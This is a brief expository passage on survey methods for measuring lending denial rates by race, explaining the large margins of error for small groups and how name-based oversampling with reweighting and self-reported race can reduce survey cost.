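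A random survey avoids the proxy's errors if most people respond, but it works poorly for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of a lender's customers and the lender denies 20% of its applications. A survey of 2,000 applicants would reach about 20 members of the group, and the margin of error for their denial rate would be about 18 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would require about 250 members, which means surveying roughly 25,000 people.

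Names can make such a survey cheaper. A researcher can send more questionnaires to people whose names suggest that they belong to the group, then give their answers less weight to correct for the oversampling. This works best for groups with distinctive names, such as Vietnamese Americans. The analysis uses only self-reported race, so respondents can correct a wrong guess based on their name.
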